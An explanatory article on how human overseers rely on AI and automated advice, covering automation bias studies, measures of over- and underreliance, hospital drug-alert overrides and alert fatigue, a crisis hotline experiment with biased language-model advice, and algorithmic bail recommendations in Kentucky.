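# How the presentation of AI explanations affects whether human overseers catch errors

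## What an overseer does with AI advice, and how reliance is measured

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks an AI system's advice or proposed action before it takes effect, and can accept, change or reject it. Overseers often approve wrong advice, and psychologists have studied why since computers began giving instructions to pilots. Much of the recent work concerns whether the overseer sees a bare answer, an answer with reasons, a probability, or an argument against the answer.

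*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a hypothetical decision of this kind. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain and, following the department's guideline, consults an AI system she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% for condition B, and 11% for eight other conditions together. Condition A fits the patient's history, so she starts treating it. The patient has condition E, one of the eight, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E. The pressures on the doctor are ordinary. She has little time, and overruling the system may feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

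The AI need not be badly made for this to happen. Suppose it has perfect calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Condition A is then still the wrong diagnosis for 24 of every 100 patients who get this reading, and the doctor is there to find some of those 24. Each time she either accepts or rejects the advice, and the advice is either right or wrong:

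| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's advice is right** | Right advice used | Underreliance: right advice lost |
| **AI's advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | The error is caught |

Overreliance is accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people can rely on a system without trusting it, for instance when they are short of time.

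The table does not show how the overseer reached the decision. Rubber-stamping means approving advice without examining it in a way that could have led to refusal. When most advice is right, most rubber-stamped approvals fall in the top left cell, where counting outcomes cannot distinguish them from careful approvals.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over tasks such as detecting malfunctions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described pilots using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and distinguished two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, as the junior doctor did. In an omission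 error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23% of these students followed all six.

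On average, they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives Skitka's other explanations: people save effort where they can, they work less hard when they share a task (even with a machine), and they treat the computer as an authority. The temptation to save effort presumably grows with the time and effort needed to check the AI's answer. People can also rely too little on warnings because of alert fatigue. After many warnings that did not matter, doctors pay less attention and override the next one, going ahead with the original order.

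Professional pilots did no better in a test recounted by Aviation Today. During simulated flights, the warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, yet the same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. What overseers say about how they check is therefore weak evidence of how they actually check. A related problem, complacency, develops when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, finds that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it.

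Skitka tested whether reminding people to check an aid's instructions reduces errors. Of 144 students, working alone or in pairs, half saw the word "Verify" attached to every instruction. Neither the reminder nor a second crew member made a measurable difference to either kind of error. Students whose training described both errors and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

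These experiments used students and simple screens, and the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found studies in which wrong AI suggestions lowered doctors' accuracy, but judged them too few or too limited in design to show how large or lasting the harm is. Language models may add another difficulty. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative, and so more likely to accept it uncritically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes more generally that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

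### Framing and explanations

Framing is the way the same information is worded, ordered, labelled or selected for display. The chest-pain system could print "76% likely to be condition A" or "24% likely to be something other than condition A". The two are equivalent, but the second encourages the doctor to consider other conditions.

An explanation is anything shown beside the AI's answer to say why the AI gave it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) surveys several kinds. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and highlighting does the same for words in a text. Some systems show similar past examples. Others give a counterfactual, which states what would have to be different about the case for the AI to answer differently. Language models can write out their reasoning in prose.

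A display can also include information about the chance of error. An uncertainty display is a number, colour or phrase that shows how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, such as the 76%. Counterevidence is information that suggests the answer is wrong, such as a blood test result that would be unusual in condition A.

An explanation can help an overseer catch a wrong answer if the overseer notices that the reasoning makes no sense. But overseers may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The earlier experiments that Schemmer and colleagues compare do not settle whether explanations help. Highlighting the influential features improved reliance in some experiments, worsened it in others, and had no effect in others.

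### Why accuracy and error-catching can move in opposite directions

Take an invented system that advises on 2,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Without an explanation, overseers accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With one, they accept 95% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong. Assume that rejecting right advice always produces a wrong decision, and that rejecting wrong advice always produces a right one. (The second assumption is generous, since a doctor who rejects condition A may settle on B when the patient has E.)

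| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 1,900) | 1,615 | 1,805 |
| Right advice rejected | 285 | 95 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong advice rejected: errors caught | 50 | 35 |
| Right decisions (of 2,000) | 1,665 (83.25%) | 1,840 (92%) |

With the explanation, accuracy rises by almost nine points, but the number of errors caught falls from 50 to 35. The advice is right in 1,900 cases and wrong in only 100, so a modest gain when it is right outweighs a serious loss when it is wrong. The explanation would therefore look successful in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

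The explanation prevents 190 rejections of correct advice but lets through 15 more errors, so whether it helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does more than about 12.7 times the harm of rejecting correct advice (190 divided by 15), the overseers did better without the explanation. It is easy to imagine a ratio that high in the emergency department.

Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general relation. If overseers accept a share *A* of the advice at random, with no ability to tell right from wrong, and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, their expected accuracy is

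accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

For any AI that is right more than half the time, this rises with *A*. The overseers in the example accept 83.25% of all advice without the explanation and 93.5% with it. People who accepted the same shares at random would score 79.9% and 89.2%, a gain of more than nine points without any ability to tell right advice from wrong. Accepting everything would score 95%, better than either group of overseers, but would catch none of the AI's errors.

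Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that a person improves on the AI's own accuracy only by rejecting more wrong advice than right advice. In the example, the overseers with the explanation don't meet this condition, because they reject 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues on interactive explanations. With static explanations, participants correctly rejected the AI's advice in 4.1% of cases and wrongly rejected it in 10.0%. Their accuracy was 61.5%, while the AI alone would have reached about 67%.

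In the flight simulator study, the aid improved students' overall accuracy but made them worse at catching its errors. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it raised correct responses from 71.85 to 83.03, which more than offset the errors of omission and commission on the other twelve. Skitka's findings that the aid improved performance and that it opened the way to new kinds of error are therefore consistent.

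### Measuring reliance from the overseer's own first answer

Counting accepted and rejected advice doesn't show whether the advice changed the overseer's decision. An overseer who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI may have abandoned the right one because of the advice, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Both cases count as accepting wrong advice, but the advice caused the error only in the first.

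Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. They exclude cases where the first answer agrees with the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They compute two measures from the remaining cases.

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

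Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Suppose an overseer judges 100 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches in 12, so her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6. In another 10 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. In the other 70 she and the AI initially agree, and in 8 of those both are wrong. If we count only outcomes, she accepts 11 of the AI's 18 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 61%, but the AI misled her in only three of those 11 cases.

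An experimenter comparing two displays wants to isolate the influence of the advice, which the three cases measure. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong treatments go ahead needs the figure of eleven instead.

Schemmer and colleagues applied the measures to 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change consistent with chance. So the highlighting helped people accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, but did not detectably help them resist wrong advice. Such help would have been hard to detect with this task,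 because participants' own first answers were right only about 55% of the time, and people who can barely do a task have little to check an explanation against.

Asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can use the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce overreliance and anchor people to their first guess. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real settings show the AI's recommendation from the start. A relative self-reliance of 70% in such an experiment therefore probably overstates how well the same people would resist wrong advice at work.

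## Hospital drug alerts and why doctors override most of them

Doctors using hospital prescribing software tend to dismiss most of its warnings, including some that are right, whereas the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed too many wrong instructions. The software compares each new prescription with the patient's other drugs and warns of interactions, where one drug changes the effect of another or the two together can do harm. Most such systems apply fixed rules from a drug database and use no machine learning, but they are still useful for studying oversight because researchers have been analysing doctors' responses to them for more than twenty years.

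With hospital drug alerts, the doctor decides first and the computer shows a warning afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues had to impose this sequence on their participants. Overriding a valid alert is underreliance.

### What the doctor sees

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the software at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Suppose a patient is taking an antibiotic and the doctor wants to add warfarin, which prevents blood clots.

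1. The doctor enters the warfarin order, perhaps with several others, and tries to sign them all.
2. The software looks up each drug in a commercial database that grades interactions as mild, intermediate or severe.
3. If it finds an interaction above the hospital's threshold, a window opens, and the doctor cannot continue without responding.
4. The window gives the category of the new drug and the category of the drug it may interact with. To learn which drugs these are and how serious the interaction is, the doctor has to click "Details".
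5. "Erase Order" cancels the warfarin. "Override" closes the window and lets the order through.

The same window could also warn that the patient was allergic to the drug or already taking it, all in the same font and colour. A single order could set off as many as 18 alerts. Stopping the antibiotic might have been the better solution, but the software did not offer that option. Overriding an alert took one click, while finding out whether it mattered took at least one more click and some reading. In the five months before the hospital changed its settings in January 2014, about a quarter of 241,915 medication orders set off at least one alert, and staff accepted 5.3% of the alerts.

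Bayview's acceptance rate was unusually low, but high override rates are normal. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

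### Which overrides are mistakes

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or may plan to monitor for the side effect with blood tests. Sometimes leaving the illness untreated is more dangerous than the interaction.

What doctors already know about a patient strongly affects whether they accept alerts based on the patient's genes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined software that warned prescribers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 912 of 949 (96%) when the patient had not been prescribed such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Presumably they took earlier use as a sign that the patient tolerated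 the drug, which is reasonable evidence but not proof that the next course will be safe.

Separating justified overrides from mistakes requires reading the patient's chart. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* for 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode the most alerts. They judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms including heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The clinics had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which may explain why providers accepted 40% of the rest.

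Results vary widely at other hospitals. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread for interaction alerts, with between 0% and 95% of overrides judged appropriate. Reviewers within the same study generally agreed with each other, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria. It is also unclear how many patients inappropriate overrides harm, since only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

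The measured override rate depends on how researchers count overrides, because a doctor may dismiss an alert and then lower the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both by clicks in the alert window and by later changes in the patient's chart. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by chart changes in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. The chart figures overstate the alerts' effect, however, because they include changes the doctors would have made anyway.

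### Does alert fatigue explain the overrides?

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which so many alerts are unimportant that dismissing them becomes a habit. Hussain and colleagues trace the idea to research on alarms in aviation and nuclear power plants, where psychologists called it the "cry-wolf effect". They cite a 1997 plane crash in which control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it went off falsely so often.

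There are two versions of this account, and they predict different things. In one, the sheer number of alerts overloads people, so doctors who see more alerts should override a larger share. In the other, people become numb to an alert they have seen many times, so each doctor's responses should get worse over time. (Programmers who approve a coding agent's actions one after another might be subject to either.)

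*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) tested whether physicians in a large teaching hospital system overrode alerts because they saw too many. Over four days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts, of which they overrode 2,280 (93%). The number of alerts a physician saw did not correlate significantly with how often that physician overrode them (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41), and physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day. Bryant and colleagues concluded that fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

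This is good evidence that doctors can override nearly all alerts even when they don't receive many, but weaker evidence that volume makes no difference. When almost everyone overrides almost everything, there is little variation to explain, and four days is too short to show the effect of habits formed over years. The statistics are also odd, because an R² of 0.03 across 461 physicians would have been highly significant. The p-value of 0.41 implies something like 25 data points, perhaps groups of physicians, and with so few points a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

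The evidence is mixed on whether responses to an alert worsen with repetition. Prescribers' acceptance of the genetic painkiller alerts stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a decline. But in a Philadelphia trial of a much more forceful alert, described below, responses were best in the first three months and then steadily worsened. This happened even though the clinicians who set off the alert saw it only three or four times each on average.

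Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest another way to tell whether doctors override alerts simply because they are tired of them. If so, they would dismiss every type at about the same rate. At Bayview before the change, doctors accepted 21.4% of allergy alerts and 2.1% of interaction alerts, counting only orders that set off a single alert. They were evidently distinguishing between types, and may have concluded that interaction alerts in particular were rarely worth acting on. If they were wrong about that but not tired of alerts, the remedy would be to explain the danger more clearly, and cutting the number of alerts might not help.

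Ray and colleagues found that researchers trying to reduce alert fatigue have seldom defined it. Of 22 systematic reviews, only one gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Override rates were among the most common measures, but only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as seasonal workload. If reviewers judged 70% of responses appropriate in the first three months after a hospital switched on an alert, and 45% a year later, that would suggest fatigue. If the rate were 45% from the first week, the hospital would have some other problem, probably a bad alert. Nobody has yet validated the measure, and it takes a lot of work because reviewers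 have to judge individual cases.

Alert fatigue may also combine several problems. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described not noticing alerts, skimming them, and having to work too hard to understand them. The doctors associated missing and skimming alerts mainly with risks to patients, and the effort of understanding them with frustration and lost time. One doctor, who had stopped expecting anything useful from the alerts, said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there", and would presumably override many of them while reporting no fatigue.

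### How many alerts it takes to find one that matters

Serious interactions are rare, so even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. The number of alerts a doctor has to read to find one that matters is

alerts per true alarm = (true alarms + false alarms) ÷ true alarms

The average number of alerts a doctor must read to find a true one is 1 divided by the precision, which is the share of alerts that are true. In an invented hospital, 20 of every 10,000 orders contain a dangerous interaction. The software flags all 20, along with 980 harmless orders, or about a tenth of the harmless ones. The precision is 2%, so a doctor has to read an average of 50 alerts to find one that matters. At Bryant and colleagues' average of 1.3 alerts a day, that takes more than five weeks. A doctor who overrides all 1,000 alerts without reading them is right 98% of the time but catches none of the dangerous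 orders.

A filter hides alerts that are unlikely to matter:

| | No filter | Filter hides half the false alarms | Filter hides 90% of false alarms and one true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms shown | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| False alarms shown | 980 | 490 | 98 |
| Alerts per true alarm | 50 | 25.5 | 6.2 |

The strictest filter cuts doctors' reading by almost nine tenths. Whether they also catch more errors depends on how they respond to the alerts that remain. If they act on 20% of true alarms without a filter, they catch four of the 20. With the strictest filter, 19 true alarms remain, so they need to act on just over 21% to catch as many, which is a small improvement. If they still act on only 20%, the filter saves time but they catch slightly fewer errors.

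Bayview tried something similar in January 2014, when it stopped showing intermediate interaction alerts and kept the severe ones, hoping that doctors would pay more attention to the alerts that remained. Among orders that set off a single alert, interaction alerts fell by about three quarters, from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after. The acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number accepted fell from 398 to 175. The higher rate may not reflect more attention, since the earlier figure included weaker alerts that doctors had more reason to dismiss. There was no visible gain in attention to other types of alert. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

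The filter also removed alerts that doctors had been accepting. If severe alerts were about as common and as often accepted before the change as after it, about 220 of the earlier acceptances came from intermediate alerts, or roughly one for every 66 intermediate alerts the hospital removed. Some of the orders doctors cancelled in response were probably harmless. The hospital did not measure drug injuries before or after the change, so whether patients were better off is unknown.

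A filter can be more selective than a severity threshold. Researchers at University of Utah Health trained a machine-learning model on records of past medication alerts to predict which ones users would ignore. When set to keep 99% of the alerts that users had acted on, the model would have cut the total number of alerts by 54.1%, and users had acted on 19.2% of the alerts that remained. These figures imply that out of every 1,000 alerts, the model would show 459, including about 88 of the 89 that users had acted on. Users would then read about five alerts for each one they would act on, down from 11.

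This is a large benefit for losing one alert in a thousand. But the model learned from what users did, and users are sometimes wrong. If doctors habitually dismiss alerts about a dangerous combination, a filter like this will learn to hide them, and the 99% figure will not reflect the mistake. A safer filter would learn from cases where reviewers judged whether the alert was valid, but few hospitals have many such cases.

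### Changing the alert itself

Hospitals have also tried changing how alerts look, what they demand and who receives them.

A tiered system gives serious warnings a different appearance from minor ones, and sometimes interrupts the doctor only for the serious ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared hospital alerts with and without tiers and found that compliance was higher with tiers. The comparison was retrospective, so other differences may have contributed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this study with another in which clinicians accepted the most serious alerts barely more often than the rest. A "severe" label probably helps only if doctors have found that the alerts carrying it usually matter.

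Another approach is to make doctors justify an override, in the hope that writing a reason will prompt some thought. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians. When clinicians ordered warfarin together with a common type of painkiller, one group saw an alert that asked for a reason to override, while a control group saw a commercial alert that required no response. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that asked for a reason (114 of 464) and 28% of the commercial alerts (154 of 560). The difference is consistent with chance, so asking for a reason had no detectable benefit.

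Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert can make a careless override look considered, because the reasons are often poor evidence of thought. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons on the menus at ten American sites, many of them irrelevant to drug interactions. "Will monitor" is among the most common choices, but when Slight and colleagues checked the charts, they found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had said they would monitor.

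A **hard stop** blocks an order until the doctor takes another step, such as phoning the pharmacy. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of a nearly hard stop for warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Clinicians saw a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To go ahead, they had to call a pharmacist or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the control group received the standard warning call from a pharmacist.

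The hard stop worked far better than any of the gentler designs. After 57% of 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 equivalent orders in the control group. But the alert also disrupted four patients' treatment. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, a third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. The ethics board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical, but it stopped the trial early.

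The investigators found no resulting infection or clot in the four patients' records. But the alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had necessary treatment delayed or omitted. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it is unclear whether it did more good than harm. The trial's main measure counted any order that a clinician dropped as a success, whether or not the patient needed the drug, so it would not have revealed the delayed or omitted treatment. Forcing people to comply makes them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect warnings.

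Hussain and colleagues compared pop-up windows that interrupt the prescriber with every other kind of alert. In studies that checked patients' charts, average acceptance was 38.67% for pop-ups and 61.57% for the alternatives (p = 0.026). Interruption may not explain this difference, because four of the seven alternatives sent the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. Two others used fax or mail, and one left the prescriber to start the check. The review concluded that only fitting alerts to people's roles appeared to raise prescribers' acceptance, while tiering, shortcuts for common corrections and required reasons did not.

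Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists discard irrelevant alerts before they reach the doctor, that they give advice more politely than an on-screen warning, and that doctors are used to consulting them about drugs. If the first reason is the main one, the pharmacist is acting as a filter and, unlike software, can read the whole chart. But the pharmacist still has to read all the false alarms, and may tire of them too. Sending alerts to the right person also avoids some unnecessary interruptions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medications that interrupted physicians who opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part of it.

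The evidence for using pharmacists comes from four studies, on subjects such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with kidney disease, and it concerns acceptance rates rather than patients' health. The Philadelphia trial is a reason for caution. Pharmacists phoned clinicians in its control group about a serious interaction, and the clinicians still reordered the drug 86.5% of the time. Ten minutes may have been too short for the call to arrive and change anyone's mind, but a call from a pharmacist does not guarantee that the doctor will listen.

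## A crisis hotline experiment: instructions compared with risk flags

Some systems recommend an action, while others, such as drug alerts, describe a danger and leave the doctor to decide what to do. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared these two forms of advice in an online experiment with 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts.

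Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call was about a man having a mental health emergency, and the participant chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A violent man may injure a medical crew, and a police response may endanger a man who is not violent. The experimenters randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

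There were five groups. One had no AI advice. The other four had advice from a language model that was either biased or unbiased, and that appeared in one of two forms:

- an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help"
- a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"

The biased model was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, while the unbiased model was equally likely to suggest the police for every group. When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, and the flag groups saw no flag. Participants knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police, so a flag implied the same action as an instruction to call them.

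### What biased advice did to decisions

Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would raise the odds for African-American men to 0.66, which is a chance of about 40%. (It would not be 46%, as it would if 1.54 were a ratio of probabilities.)

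| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American compared with white | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
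| Non-experts: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups detectably differently. Biased instructions led both to treat the groups differently, and clinical experience gave little protection. Biased flags produced no significant disparity.

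The case for flags is weaker than it looks in the table, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another may not differ significantly. For clinicians judging African-American men, the published confidence intervals imply that the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be chance (p of about 0.25). The gap between 1.49 and 0.79 for Muslim men is clearer (p of about 0.03).

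### Did flags leave room for judgment, or just have less influence?

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. A simpler possibility is that people took little notice of the flags, which would also remove the bias but would weaken the effect of good advice just as much. Comparing how strongly each group followed the AI can separate the two explanations. The next table gives the odds ratio for calling the police when the AI suggested it, compared with when it did not.

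| | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Everyone followed instructions, whether or not the model behind them was biased. Non-experts did not respond significantly to either kind of flag. The flags seem to have prevented biased decisions in this group because they had almost no effect, so giving non-experts no AI advice would have worked about as well.

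Clinicians followed the unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38) but not the biased ones (odds ratio 0.87). This is the best evidence that a flag lets an overseer tell good advice from bad. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it proposed calling the police so often. But the difference between the two odds ratios is only borderline significant (p-value about 0.05), and even the unbiased flags influenced clinicians less than instructions did. For a clinician who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, the odds ratio of 2.74 for instructions raises the figure to 54%, while 1.57 raises it to 40%. The weaker influence of flags is a disadvantage if the man really is dangerous.

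The experiment can't show how large that loss is, because the calls had no established right answers. "Unbiased" meant the model treated patient groups alike, which it could do while giving bad advice to all of them. Adam and colleagues therefore measured disparities between patient groups, not overreliance or underreliance. The two forms of advice also differed in more than wording. The instruction groups received a message on every call, including explicit recommendations for medical help, which may have widened the gap between their responses to the two kinds of advice.

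Other features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. Participants faced no consequences for a bad decision. The model was GPT-2, an early language model that the experimenters biased by training it further on 2,000 short sentences. Participants saw only a line of advice, which makes the model's age less important, but a current model could add a fluent justification to either form of advice. The summaries stated race outright, which may have put participants on their guard and hidden prejudices that a name or an accent would have triggered. One summary said that the man had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim, which might also have made him seem less likely to turn violent.

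### Recommendations to judges and pilots

A change in Kentucky law provides a test with real decisions. Judges there decide whether a defendant must pay money bail to get out of jail before trial. A scoring system already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate, but did not change how the ratings were calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

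Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. Being just below the line raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 points after it. The 6.2-point difference is large, since only 16% of defendants near the line had been avoiding money bail. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, so part of the difference may come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases, which puts the effect of the recommendation itself between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

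The recommendation had an effect even in cases where the rating gave judges almost no information. Among defendants facing minor charges who had none of the risk factors, the share avoiding money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright's explanation, given to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, is that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" once the legislature has recommended it.

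McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse this kind of influence mathematically. In one version of their model, going against a recommendation has a cost for the decision-maker whether or not it leads to an error. Applied to the hotline, suppose a worker considers it three times as bad to leave a violent man to a medical crew as to send the police to a harmless one. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of violence, she calls the police when

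3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 25%

Now suppose that going against the AI feels 0.4 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless man. The cost is added to whichever option the AI advised against:

- If the AI says to call the police, she calls them when 3*p* + 0.4 > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 15%.
- If the AI says to send medical help, she calls the police when 3*p* > 1 − *p* + 0.4, or *p* > 35%.

When she puts a man's risk between 15% and 35%, she does what the AI recommends, even though the advice has not changed her estimate. The recommendation influences her just as strongly when the AI is wrong. A flag that gave the same information without a recommendation could remove this influence, which is probably the best argument for flags.

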